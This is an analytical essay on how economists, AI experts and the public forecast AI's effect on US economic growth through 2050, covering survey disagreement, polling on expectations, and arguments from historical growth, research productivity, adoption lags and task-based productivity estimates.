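Y is growth, R is whether AI progress is rapid, and I is the individual forecaster. E stands for an average and Var for a variance. The first term is people's own uncertainty about growth once the scenario is known. The second is how far their expectations differ from one another when they all assume the same scenario. The third is the spread that arises because growth differs between the scenarios. It can be divided again, into each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen and disagreement between people about the odds. For the economists' forecasts of growth in the late 2040s, the four parts are:

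| Source of the spread | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within the same scenario | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

Only the second and fourth rows measure disagreement between people, and the second is about 65 times as large as the fourth. For the invented pair, the same two shares were 3% and 11%. The AI experts' shares were 31% and 0.4%, a similar pattern to the economists'. By far the largest part of the spread, though, is uncertainty, because most respondents don't know how fast the economy will grow, whatever AI can do.

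The 0.3% is so small partly because these economists expect rapid AI progress to have little effect on growth. A quarter of them give rapid progress a chance of 20% or more, and another quarter give it less than 7%. If two economists at those levels both think rapid progress would add one percentage point to growth, their disagreement about how likely it is makes a difference of only 0.13 points between their forecasts. If both thought it would add 20 points, the same disagreement would make a difference of 2.7 points.

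The method also counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. Merging the slow and moderate scenarios hides the question on which the economists' probabilities vary most, though this probably matters little because their growth forecasts for the two scenarios are less than a percentage point apart. A more serious problem is that the scenarios stop at 2030. Two economists who agree completely about AI in 2030 may still expect it to have very different abilities in 2045, and the method would count the resulting gap in their forecasts as a dispute about economic effects. One of the economists wrote that the state of AI in 2030 has very little bearing on its state in 2050. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may also have pictured different abilities under the same scenario label, but think this had a limited effect.

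The result for 2030 is similar, at 16.1% against 0.3%, and avoids most of this problem. So it seems safe to conclude that the surveyed economists would still disagree about growth if they agreed about near-term AI, though this is less certain for 2050.

Cunningham could also be right about the best-known published estimates, which come from different people. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* compares Daron Acemoglu's projection that AI will raise US productivity by 0.71% over ten years with Anton Korinek's scenarios, in which growth reaches 18% a year. It identifies three questions behind the gap, starting with which jobs AI can automate. Karger and colleagues write that sceptical and optimistic growth theorists partly agree on the mechanisms but apply them to very different AI.

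### How much weight the survey can bear

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 economists and AI experts to take part. Only 147 (3%) finished the survey, and 121 met the criteria for inclusion. People willing to spend a working day forecasting the effects of AI may not think like those who declined. The researchers had also hoped to recruit about 50 very well-known economists, such as Nobel Prize winners, but got only two.

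The researchers corrected for some of this by giving more weight to under-represented kinds of economist. Economists with more than 20 years of experience made up 57% of those invited but 26% of those who took part, and Europeans were over-represented. Under rapid progress, the weighting lowered the economists' forecasts for the late 2040s from 4.0% to 3.5% for growth and from 58% to 55% for labour force participation. The broad picture stays the same, but half of the gap between 3.5% and 4.5% is due to who answered. Weighting can't correct for differences that the researchers didn't observe, such as how closely people had followed AI.

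Respondents may not have fully accepted the rapid scenario when they answered questions about it. Their explanations suggest that those who departed from the description mostly imagined AI that was better at mental work and worse at physical work, which would tend to hold growth down. Under rapid progress, the median economist expects people to use generative AI for 24% of working hours in 2030 and only 62% in 2050, even though AI would by then have been able to do most tasks as reliably as people, and at no greater cost, for 20 years. Laws, habits and a preference for human service might keep AI out of much of the economy for that long, but respondents who doubted the scenario and assumed something milder would have given much the same answers.

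The survey's design may also have kept forecasts close to historical figures. Respondents saw a chart of past growth as they entered their forecasts, and Karger and colleagues suggest that some may have relied on it too much. The income forecasts look like an example. Median household income was $80,610 in 2023, and the median economist expects it to be $93,175 in 2050 after inflation, a rise of 16%. At the growth rates these economists forecast, the economy would be about 85% larger in 2050 than in 2025. They also expect workers' share of output to fall from 55% to 50%, but that and population growth would explain only part of the gap between income growth and economic growth. Many respondents probably started from each historical figure and adjusted it slightly.

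To catch typing errors, the researchers asked experts and superforecasters to look again at any growth forecast below −2% or above 30%. They didn't reveal these limits, and people could keep their answers, but the upper limit meant that the researchers asked anyone who expected explosive growth to reconsider. After this and several other checks, the superforecasters' median growth forecast for the late 2040s under rapid progress fell from 4.5% to 4.0% and the AI experts' fell from 5.4% to 5.3%, while the economists' did not change.

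Karger and colleagues also capped growth at 10% in the pooled distributions so that a few outliers would not dominate the variance. The cap doesn't affect the medians, but it treats forecasts of 12% and 200% as the same, so the analysis of disagreement leaves out most of the distance between the two views of 2050. The symmetrical bell curves probably understate the top end as well, because the forecasts skew upward. Under rapid progress, the economists' range for the late 2040s extends 2.5 percentage points below the median and 3.5 above it. The true chances of growth above 10% may therefore be somewhat higher than the table shows.

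No one forecast the growth rate for 2030 to 2044 either. Someone who expected AI to double the economy in the 2030s and growth to return to normal by 2045 would therefore have appeared to hold the moderate-change view. One economist noted that growth from 2045 to 2050 could be much lower if businesses adopt AI mainly between 2040 and 2045 than if they adopt it later.

The survey closed in February 2026, so the answers don't reflect AI advances later that year. Respondents would probably now consider rapid progress more likely. But this would hardly change the economists' growth forecasts, since even certainty of rapid progress would only raise their median forecast from 2.5% to 3.5%. To expect a transformed economy, they would have to change their minds about the economic effects of very capable AI.

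Results from a second set of respondents support this, since they gave rapid AI progress better odds than respondents in the main survey did but forecast growth that was at most slightly higher. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members answer forecasting questions every month, completed a shorter version of the survey in February and early March 2026. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in the main survey. The panel's economists forecast growth of 3.0% for the late 2040s, and 4.0% under rapid progress, each half a percentage point higher than in the main survey. The panel's AI experts also gave rapid progress better odds, 23% against 15%, but their unconditional growth forecast was the same 3.0%. The two samples contain different people, so comparing them is only a rough test of how growth forecasts change as expectations of AI rise.

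### Other polls

In a survey published in 2024, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when AI would outperform people at every task, and the median answer was 2047. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows that, well before the latest results, many specialists expected AI to be better than people at everything by about the time the typical forecaster expects economic growth of 2.5% or 3%.

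Newer polls of economists are more upbeat about AI and less precise. In October 2026 the Financial Times published a survey of 94 economists in Asia, Europe and the US. Búsqueda's *La economía mundial se encamina a un auge impulsado por IA*, which carried the story in Spanish, reports that 54% expected AI to bring significant economic benefits and productivity gains to many or almost all G20 countries over the next decade. The economists did not expect mass job losses. They thought most countries would gain by adopting AI developed elsewhere, as happened with electricity and computers.

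The World Economic Forum surveyed chief economists in August 2026. Gulf News' *WEF survey* reports that 97% expected AI use to increase over the following 12 months and 69% expected meaningful productivity gains. The Tribune's *AI adoption set to accelerate* (2026) adds that they expected the benefits to reach all industries within three years, and that they now expected them sooner than before in slower-moving industries such as farming, mining and construction. That is much sooner than many economists suggested to Karger and colleagues, when they described decades of delay. But 61% of the chief economists doubted that investment in data centres would create a significant share of the world's new jobs.

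Economists have mostly blamed high interest rates and bad management for recent job losses among graduates and at technology firms. But they are starting to take seriously the possibility that AI will disrupt the labour market soon, according to a New York Times report cited by Chivers (2026) in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*.

The Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly polls a panel of leading US economists, and has also asked them whether AI will substantially raise growth over the next decade. According to Karger and colleagues, most of the panel agreed in 2025 that AI would raise productivity but were unsure by how much.

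These polls can't show how many economists hold each view of 2050, because words like "significant" and "meaningful" could describe an extra 0.3 points of growth a year or an extra 3. Búsqueda gives World Bank figures that suggest even the lower end would count as significant. World productivity growth averaged 1.4% a year in the 2000s and 1.1% in the 2010s, and the bank expects about 0.8% this decade unless technology changes the trend. An economist who expected AI to restore the pace of the 2000s would be forecasting a gain of 0.6 points a year, and could fairly call that significant.

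## What the public expects

Polls can measure how much change people expect from AI, when they expect it and whether they think it will be good. Pollsters mostly ask whether it will be good, and we can learn little from the answers about how much change people expect. People who call AI bad for the country may be thinking of mass unemployment or of fake news, and those who call it good may expect a cure for cancer or quicker paperwork.

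### How much change people expect

The clearest numbers come from a survey by Karger and colleagues, which included 401 members of the public recruited through an online research platform. The public's median forecast for total US economic growth in 2045 to 2049 is 2.8% a year, or 4.5% if AI progress by 2030 is rapid. Both figures fall between the economists' forecasts and the AI experts'. On average, the public gives rapid progress an 18.1% chance, slightly higher than either group does. When the public's forecasts are combined, the chance of growth above 10% is 0.8%.

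By this measure the typical member of the public holds the moderate-change view, but the evidence is weak. Only 261 people answered the growth question, and the researchers did not weight the answers to match the US population. Few people think about the economy in percentage points of GDP growth, so the public may have relied even more than the economists did on the chart of past growth they were shown.

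The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel compares AI with earlier inventions on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are a "technology of the decade" (level 7), electricity is a technology of the century (8), agriculture is a technology of the millennium (9) and the rise of humans is level 10. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 the public's average expectation for AI's impact by 2040 was 7.25, and the experts' was 8.06. The typical member of the public therefore expects an impact between those of credit cards and electricity. An average near 7 can still include some chance of a much larger impact. For example, someone who gives level 7 a 90% chance and level 10 a 10% chance has an average of only 7.3.

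Ordinary polls use vaguer wording and find bigger expectations. In Fox News polls, the share of US voters who thought AI would change the way we live "a lot" in the next few years rose from 43% in 2023 to 53% in 2025, when another 34% said "some". The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,532 adults in 32 countries in March and April 2026 (Malay Mail, 2026), and 66% expected products and services using AI to change their daily lives profoundly within three to five years (Ipsos, *AI Monitor 2026*, 2026).

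But 54% in the same survey said that AI had already changed their daily lives profoundly in the past three to five years. The economy grew at an ordinary pace during that time, so the kind of change they called profound doesn't require fast growth. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026) reports that 58% of US voters already found their lives noticeably different because of AI.

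Comparisons with computers and the internet have the same limitation. In June 2025 Gallup found that 56% of Americans expected AI to affect society more than the internet had, and 57% more than the computer had. US income per person kept growing at about 2% a year through the arrival of both, so AI could have a larger effect than either and still leave growth close to normal. *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reports a July 2026 poll in which 71% of voters saw AI as the start of a new industrial revolution. That doesn't necessarily mean they expect rapid transformation, since the first industrial revolution took generations.

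One Gallup question came close to asking people which of the two views they held, but it combined how large the change would be with whether it would be good. Newsmax's *Gallup Poll* (2025) reports that 49% of respondents called AI the latest in a long line of technologies that people will learn to use to improve their lives, and 49% called it very different from earlier technologies and a threat to humans and society. Neither answer fit people who thought AI was both very different and wonderful.

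Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. They may expect only a small reduction. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the public expected 60% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050, or 57.7% if AI progress is rapid, compared with 62.6% in January 2025. Both declines are smaller than the economists forecast. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, 59% of voters thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created over five years, but 69% of employed voters were unconcerned about losing their own. These beliefs are consistent if people expect AI to eliminate some jobs but not most.

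### When people expect it

The most detailed evidence on timing comes from Sweden. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey, conducted between June and October 2024, of 1,026 adults drawn from a random sample of the population. Respondents said whether AI would lead to each of six developments, and those who said yes chose the period in which they expected it to happen. The table combines some of these periods.

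| Development | Within 10 years | In 11 to 20 years | In more than 20 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57.3% | 21.2% | 4.1% | 17.4% |
| Major increase in unemployment | 27.8% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 59.1% |
| Major improvement in living standards | 20.2% | 16.4% | 3.7% | 59.7% |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 27.8% | 9.5% | 1.4% | 61.3% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 9.5% | 13.7% | 10.8% | 66.1% |
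| AI that does all jobs as well as humans | 13.1% | 9.8% | 5.4% | 71.6% |

Medical breakthroughs were the only development that most Swedes thought would ever happen. Nearly three-quarters thought AI would never do every job as well as people can, and only about one in five expected a major improvement in living standards within ten years. People disagreed mainly about whether dramatic changes would happen at all, since most of those who expected them thought they would come within 20 years.

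The "never" column probably overstates how sure people were. The questionnaire offered only "will" and "will not", so anyone without an opinion had to pick one or skip the question. Asking about jobs may also have encouraged scepticism. Fors Connolly and colleagues point out that the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not give the same chance to the automation of all occupations until 2116. The Swedish question resembled the one about occupations.

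Some of the answers also seem inconsistent. More Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence (34%) than AI that can do every job (28%). Many people probably judged each scenario separately and had no overall picture of how capable AI would become. The answers could both be right, though, since an AI could escape human control without being able to do some manual jobs, such as cutting hair.

More recently, Americans have underestimated how fast AI would improve, at least in software. In the spring 2026 round of the expert panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The public's median answer was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. The public also expected the best model to reach this success rate on tasks of about three hours by the end of 2026. The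 evaluation group METR published a result of three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected.

### Whether people think it will be good

The best-known comparison of public and expert opinion is *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025 by Pew Research Center, a US research organisation. Pew asked 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts about the next 20 years. Only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 56% of the experts. The gap was wider on the economy, where 21% of the public and 69% of the experts expected a positive effect. The public was also more likely to expect AI to lead to fewer jobs (64% against 39%).

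Pew found that 74% of the experts it surveyed thought AI was extremely or very likely to make people more productive, but only 17% of the public did. The low public figure may mean that few Americans expect rapid economic growth, which would require a huge rise in output per worker. But the question was about making humans more productive, so someone who expects machines to replace workers could also reasonably say no.

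Opinion has since become somewhat more negative. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, in which 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years and 40% a negative one. The 2025 figures were 17% and 35%, though that question asked about the United States rather than society. Respondents in 2026 were less pessimistic about their own lives, with 23% expecting a positive effect and 31% a negative one. Adults under 30, who use AI more than older adults, were the most pessimistic about society.

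In the same survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. These answers reflect the pace people want, not the economic growth they expect. Someone who expects AI to add half a percentage point to growth can still think it is spreading through schools too fast.

People who fear AI more may also expect it to change more. Fors Connolly and colleagues grouped Swedish respondents who gave similar answers. In the largest group, 47% of the sample, most people expected medical breakthroughs and better living standards, and few expected mass unemployment (21%) or uncontrollable superintelligence (11%). Most people in the next largest group, 42% of the sample, also expected medical breakthroughs, but 70% expected mass unemployment and 65% expected uncontrollable superintelligence. This pattern is partly explained by the fact that three of the five developments used to group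 respondents were bad ones. Even so, people can be pessimistic about AI and still expect it to matter.

Answers about whether AI is beneficial also depend heavily on who is asked and how. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI's effect on the US over the next 20 years, 42% of its public panel expected it to be positive, more than double Pew's share. The panel's members answer long forecasting surveys, and people willing to do that may be unusually interested in technology. The same could be true of the people recruited online for the public's growth forecasts. Answers also differ by country, with 85% of people in China thinking AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 38% in the United States, according to Ipsos figures reported by Malay Mail.

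### Whether forecasts of rapid progress change people's minds

If people expect modest change only because they haven't heard the faster forecasts, hearing one should change their expectations. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in an experiment on 2,440 US adults in March 2024, described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). They randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups read that experts predicted AI would be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth received no date.

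Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, rated how worried they were about losing work, and gave their views on policies such as retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation. The forecasts had little effect. The three groups that read one were, when combined, slightly more worried than the group that did not, but they expected job losses at about the same time and supported the policies about as much. Only the 2060 group was significantly more worried when each group was compared separately, which is surprising if people worry more about nearer threats.

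Menon and Zhang describe Americans' beliefs about automation as "stubborn", but people may not have believed the forecasts. The researchers suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than an imminent date. Doubting the 2026 forecast would have been reasonable, since AI has not replaced nurses this year. But the researchers did not test how credible people found the forecasts. Also, a significant result in only one group does not show that the groups differed from each other.

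The treatment may also have been too weak. Participants read one short text about a subject already constantly in the news. With about 610 people in each group, assuming equal sizes, the share giving a particular answer would have to differ by almost six percentage points between two groups to be statistically significant, so the study would probably have missed a real shift of three points. Some policies may have had little room to gain support, because the public surveyed by Karger and colleagues already favoured retraining, a job guarantee and a universal basic income, although only 14% of the economists backed the job guarantee and 37% the basic income.

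Later polls suggest that beliefs can change, at least about jobs. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce jobs rose from 62% to 75% between 2025 and 2026. A year of using AI and reading about it seems to have changed people's views when reading one paragraph did not, although these polls can't separate the effect of better AI from that of news about layoffs.

Expectations about the overall size of the change have moved much less. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average on Silver's scale rose by 0.39 among the Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, 0.20 among its experts and 0.07 among the public.

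## Why most economists expect gradual change

Economists who forecast growth of about 2.5% in the 2040s rely heavily on how the US economy absorbed earlier inventions. Their argument has three premises:

1. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, cars, computers and the internet.
2. Those technologies sustained the 2% rate but did not raise it.
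3. AI is a technology of the same kind.

If all three are true, AI will probably keep income per person growing at about 2% a year, with at most a temporary boost. Charles Jones discusses this possibility in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* but also takes the case for faster growth seriously. In *AI links 8/21/2026*, the economist Arnold Kling calls the essay a fairly standard economist's take.

### The 2% record

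US income per person has stayed very close to a path of 2% annual growth for 150 years, despite falling sharply in the Great Depression and rebounding during the Second World War. Growth at that rate makes people about twenty times richer over the period. Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist, describes the inventions of those years. Edison's experiments with electric light were just getting underway in the 1870s, and fifty years later electricity had transformed factories and cities. Engines, aeroplanes, antibiotics, transistors, personal computers and the internet also changed how people lived, but apparently none of these technologies changed the long-run growth rate.

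The history of computers suggests that a fast-improving technology doesn't necessarily speed up economic growth. An ordinary desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet growth stayed near 2%. Someone who knew in 1970 that this improvement was coming might well have predicted that most workers would be obsolete by now.

Life can change enormously at that rate. In 2022 the AI researcher Mohammad Bavarian wrote that he could see US growth rising to 20% or more within ten years. The economist Tyler Cowen disagreed in *The forthcoming rate of economic growth* (Marginal Revolution, 2022). He pointed out that the industrial revolution that started around 1870 produced an entirely different world within fifty years, yet he knew of no extreme growth figures from those decades. So unfamiliar machines everywhere in 2050 would not by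 themselves refute the moderate-change view.

Growth has sometimes exceeded 2% for years at a time. From 1951 to 1973, income per person grew by roughly 2.6% a year, after allowing for population growth of about 1.4%. In the late 1990s, when businesses were buying computers and going online, total output grew by more than 4% a year for four years running.

Neither boom lasted. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2024) reports that TFP in US private business grew by 1.1% a year from 1990 to 2003 but by only 0.6% from 2003 to 2022. In *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, says it thinks the country is in a productivity rut, in contrast to the period from 1947 to 2007, when output per hour rose by 2.3% a year. It hopes AI will help end the rut but does not expect a revolution in the next decade.

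The two booms added between half a percentage point and a little over one point to yearly growth in income per person. If AI progresses rapidly, the median economist expects it to add one point to growth, which would be another boom of this size.

The record is limited evidence because it covers one country and starts in 1870, when growth was already far faster than it had been for most of history. It shows that growth can stay steady through great inventions, but it doesn't rule out earlier accelerations.

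### Why great inventions did not speed up growth

Electricity and computers left the growth rate unchanged, which seems odd. Jones suggests in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth might have slowed without them. This can't be tested directly, but there is good evidence that steady growth takes more and more research.

Growth theorists give ideas a special role because any number of people can use the same idea. One more computer makes one worker more productive, as Jones explains in his 2024 talk, and a thousand workers need a thousand computers. A single new idea can make all of them more productive at once. Long-run growth in income per person therefore depends on the flow of new ideas, and that depends on how many people are looking for them and how much each one finds. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find*, write this as:

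growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity

They tested it on computer chips. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by about 41% a year. Chipmakers kept up this pace for decades, but they came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Since the growth rate on the left of the equation stayed the same, research productivity must have fallen to about one-eighteenth of its earlier level.

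Research productivity here means the percentage improvement per researcher. A chip engineer today adds far more transistors than one did in 1971, but doubling the number on a chip takes more work now because the number is so much larger. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in other industries, products and firms. For the US economy as a whole, they estimate that research effort has to double about every 13 years just to keep growth constant.

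The United States has managed this partly by educating more people and devoting more of its resources to research. Neither can continue forever, since people cannot spend their whole lives in school and a country cannot employ everyone as a researcher. Jones (2023) calls such sources of growth inherently temporary in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*. In a 2025 talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, he adds that AI could help supply the extra research that 2% growth requires.

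By a rough calculation, if research productivity keeps halving every 13 years, research effort must grow about 3.8-fold in 25 years to keep economic growth steady. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows about 4% a year. If that slows to 2% as populations age, human effort would grow only 1.6-fold, and AI would have to do more than half of all research by the end of the period to make up the difference. Without AI, economic growth of 2% a year would fall to about 1.2%, assuming that progress comes only from research and that each advance makes the next one harder to the same degree as before. An economist can therefore expect AI to do a large share of research and still forecast ordinary growth.

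But this argument works only if AI adds research effort slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse also assume that discoveries keep getting harder, yet in their conservative scenario AI research effort grows fivefold every year. If that effort is a good substitute for human research, it would grow much faster than the amount of research needed for steady growth, which doubles every 13 years. Bloom and colleagues show how much extra research steady growth needs, but they don't estimate how much AI will supply.

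### Whether AI belongs with electricity and computers

The main objection to the third premise is that earlier machines left people to do the thinking. Steam engines and electric motors replaced muscle, and computers replaced calculation, but as Jones puts it, a person still had to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If AI could make those decisions, it would do something no machine in the 150-year record has done, so the record would be a poor guide to its effects.

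Economists reasonably reply that many earlier inventions also automated part of the work of having ideas. Better instruments let scientists observe things they could not have observed unaided, and computers took over calculations that once occupied rooms full of people. Research became more productive in those tasks, but growth did not accelerate. If AI takes over only some intellectual tasks, it will continue the same long process, and the tasks left to people could limit its effect. The third premise is therefore much more plausible for AI that automates part of research than for AI that automates all of it.

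Jones does not fully accept the premise himself. He calls a scenario in which AI merely maintains 2% growth pessimistic but possible. In his February 2026 slides, he says AI will change the world "much more" between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that people disagree about AI's future mainly because they interpret the history of technology differently, and that the dispute has little to do with AI technology itself. Some people see a series of inventions that each levelled off, while others see a long acceleration made up of many such inventions. The paper also argues that those who consider a transformation inevitable have a heavy burden of proof. That seems right, but the burden doesn't fall on people like Cotra, who say only that rapid transformation has a good chance of happening. The technology also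 matters more than the paper suggests, because researchers can test whether AI systems can choose hypotheses and design experiments without human help.

### From invention to widespread use

How much a technology raises yearly growth depends on how long people take to put it to use. An invention that eventually doubles output adds about 1.7 percentage points to yearly growth if its effects are spread over 40 years, and about 7 points if they are spread over ten.

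The usual example of a technology that spread slowly is electricity in factories. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, described it in a July 2026 conference speech, *What will be left for us to work on* (AI as Normal Technology). Before electricity, a large steam engine powered the whole factory through gears and belts. Owners first tried replacing the engine with an electric generator and leaving everything else alone, which did not work well. Electricity's advantage was that it could deliver power wherever a machine needed it, so owners could arrange the factory around an assembly line. They took about 40 years to work this out and act on it. They had to change how they trained, hired and fired workers, and the country needed new labour laws.

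Computers were slow to raise productivity too. Large companies had used them since the 1950s, yet in 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The productivity boom came about a decade later. A firm gains little from just typing its paper forms into a computer, and more from using the computer to track every sale and reorganising its ordering, warehouses and staff around that information. Jones estimates that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy.

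Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow this pattern, as they argued in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI in scale with the industrial revolution, but call it "normal" because they expect its economic effects to arrive through the same gradual process as those of earlier technologies.

In his 2026 speech, Narayanan divided the process into four stages, with programming as his example. First, AI models become more capable. Next, companies build products such as coding agents, which can write and test software by themselves. Then early users learn by trial and error how to work with those products. Finally, organisations and whole industries restructure to suit the technology. Firms might, for example, stop buying standard software and have AI write programs for each team. Narayanan thinks this last stage takes decades and has not really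 started, even in software, where people adopted AI unusually early.

He also thinks many businesses have good reason to wait. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time might handle the same 70% of tasks correctly every time, so a firm could use it for those. But it might instead fail unpredictably at any task 30% of the time, which would make it useless for work that nobody checks. Narayanan's team measured consistency and other aspects of reliability in models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

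The original essay also played down how much people were using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The survey also found that AI had spread faster than the personal computer. They gave this comparison little weight because a PC was expensive, while anyone can try a chatbot for little or nothing.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens disputes the claim that AI will spread slowly. Chatbots are cheap to try, which can support the opposite conclusion, because low cost helps a technology spread quickly. To use electricity, factories had to buy motors and wait for power lines, whereas people can use AI on phones and computers they already own. A better model can replace an older one in millions of workplaces on the same day.

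AI might also do some of the work of installing itself. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, an AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's records, draft new procedures and teach employees to use them. This could shorten the slowest stage considerably, but some delays would remain because people would still have to change laws, agree on who is liable for mistakes and decide how much authority to give a machine.

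The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues still expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. Their median forecast is that, if AI progresses rapidly, people will use it in 24% of working hours by 2030. That would be at least a sevenfold increase in a few years from the figures Narayanan and Kapoor cited. These economists must therefore expect heavy use of AI to raise output only modestly at first.

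The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, makes a more fundamental criticism in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It predicts that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself in a loop, and that the resulting systems will be so capable that calculations about what AI can't do will no longer matter. Narayanan partly accepts this point, since he offers his framework as a guide "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself.

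But he doubts that self-improvement would transform the economy quickly. New medical treatments need clinical trials that often last 10 to 15 years and involve thousands of patients, and a better model cannot compute the results. He also expects AI to improve fastest at tasks whose answers are easy to check, and he sees creativity as a major barrier to humanlike AI. In July 2026 he thought language models were nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries. He allowed for a few possible exceptions in narrow areas such as the Erdős problems, a collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Proofs are easier to check than most research, so success there fits his argument. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* also lists an August 2026 article on two case studies in which AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research.

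Adoption lags are a much better reason to expect an ordinary economy in 2030 than in 2050. Narayanan himself expects people to have fundamentally reorganised work within a couple of decades. If AI took 40 years to have its full effect, as electricity did in factories, most of that effect would still arrive before 2075. A lag delays the gains and spreads them out, but does not determine how large they are.

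### How task-based estimates produce small numbers

Some economists estimate AI's effects directly from the tasks it can do, without relying on historical comparisons. The most influential estimate comes from Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics. His method uses a version of a result called Hulten's theorem:

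TFP gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

If tasks that account for a tenth of all costs become 20% cheaper, for example, the economy can produce the same output for 2% less. Acemoglu's estimate for the US takes four steps:

1. **Tasks exposed to AI: about 20%.** This comes from a 2023 study that judged which tasks a language model could help people do in at most half the usual time.
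2. **Exposed tasks that are profitable to automate within ten years: 23%.** Multiplying 20% by 23% leaves 4.6% of the economy's tasks.
3. **Cost saving on those tasks: about 15%.** Experiments suggest that AI reduces labour costs by 27% on average. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the tasks, so the total saving is about 15.4%.
4. **Total gain: about 0.7%.** Multiplying 4.6% by 15.4% gives a TFP gain of 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

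Acemoglu considers even this too high. Most of the experiments tested AI on tasks with clear measures of success, such as simple writing and customer service, and he expects smaller savings on tasks that depend more on context. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI* reports his final estimate, a productivity gain of roughly 0.05% a year. He expects GDP to rise somewhat more, by 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade, because higher productivity also encourages investment.

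The 23% in the second step is probably the weakest input. It comes from research on computer vision, which covers tasks such as inspecting products with cameras. A company may have to build and train a vision system for one job, whereas the same chatbot can help with thousands of tasks at almost no extra cost. The share of language tasks that are profitable to automate could therefore be much higher.

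The method multiplies its inputs, so making a few of them more optimistic quickly raises the result. The first row below uses Acemoglu's figures, and each later row changes one more of them for illustration.

| Assumption | Tasks exposed | Profitable share | Cost saving | TFP gain per year over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's figures | 20% | 23% | 15% | 0.07 points |
| All exposed tasks are profitable | 20% | 100% | 15% | 0.3 points |
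| Twice as many tasks are also exposed | 40% | 100% | 15% | 0.6 points |
| The cost saving is also twice as large | 40% | 100% | 31% | 1.2 points |

Other economists use similar methods but get higher estimates. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate that AI will add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year to TFP growth, according to Karger and colleagues. Aghion and Bunel also start from estimates of what GPT-4 could do, but vary how widely firms adopt AI and what share of tasks firms can profitably automate. Economists at the OECD estimate gains of 0.25 to 0.6 points. They use separate exposure figures for each sector and model how sectors affect one another, so industries that make little use of AI limit the total gain.

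In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, adapts Acemoglu's method of counting exposed work. It counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. It also makes its own estimate of cost savings, based on recent studies of businesses that use AI. The group projects that AI will make US GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 than it would otherwise have been, and 3.7% higher by 2075, which is less than two years of normal economic growth.

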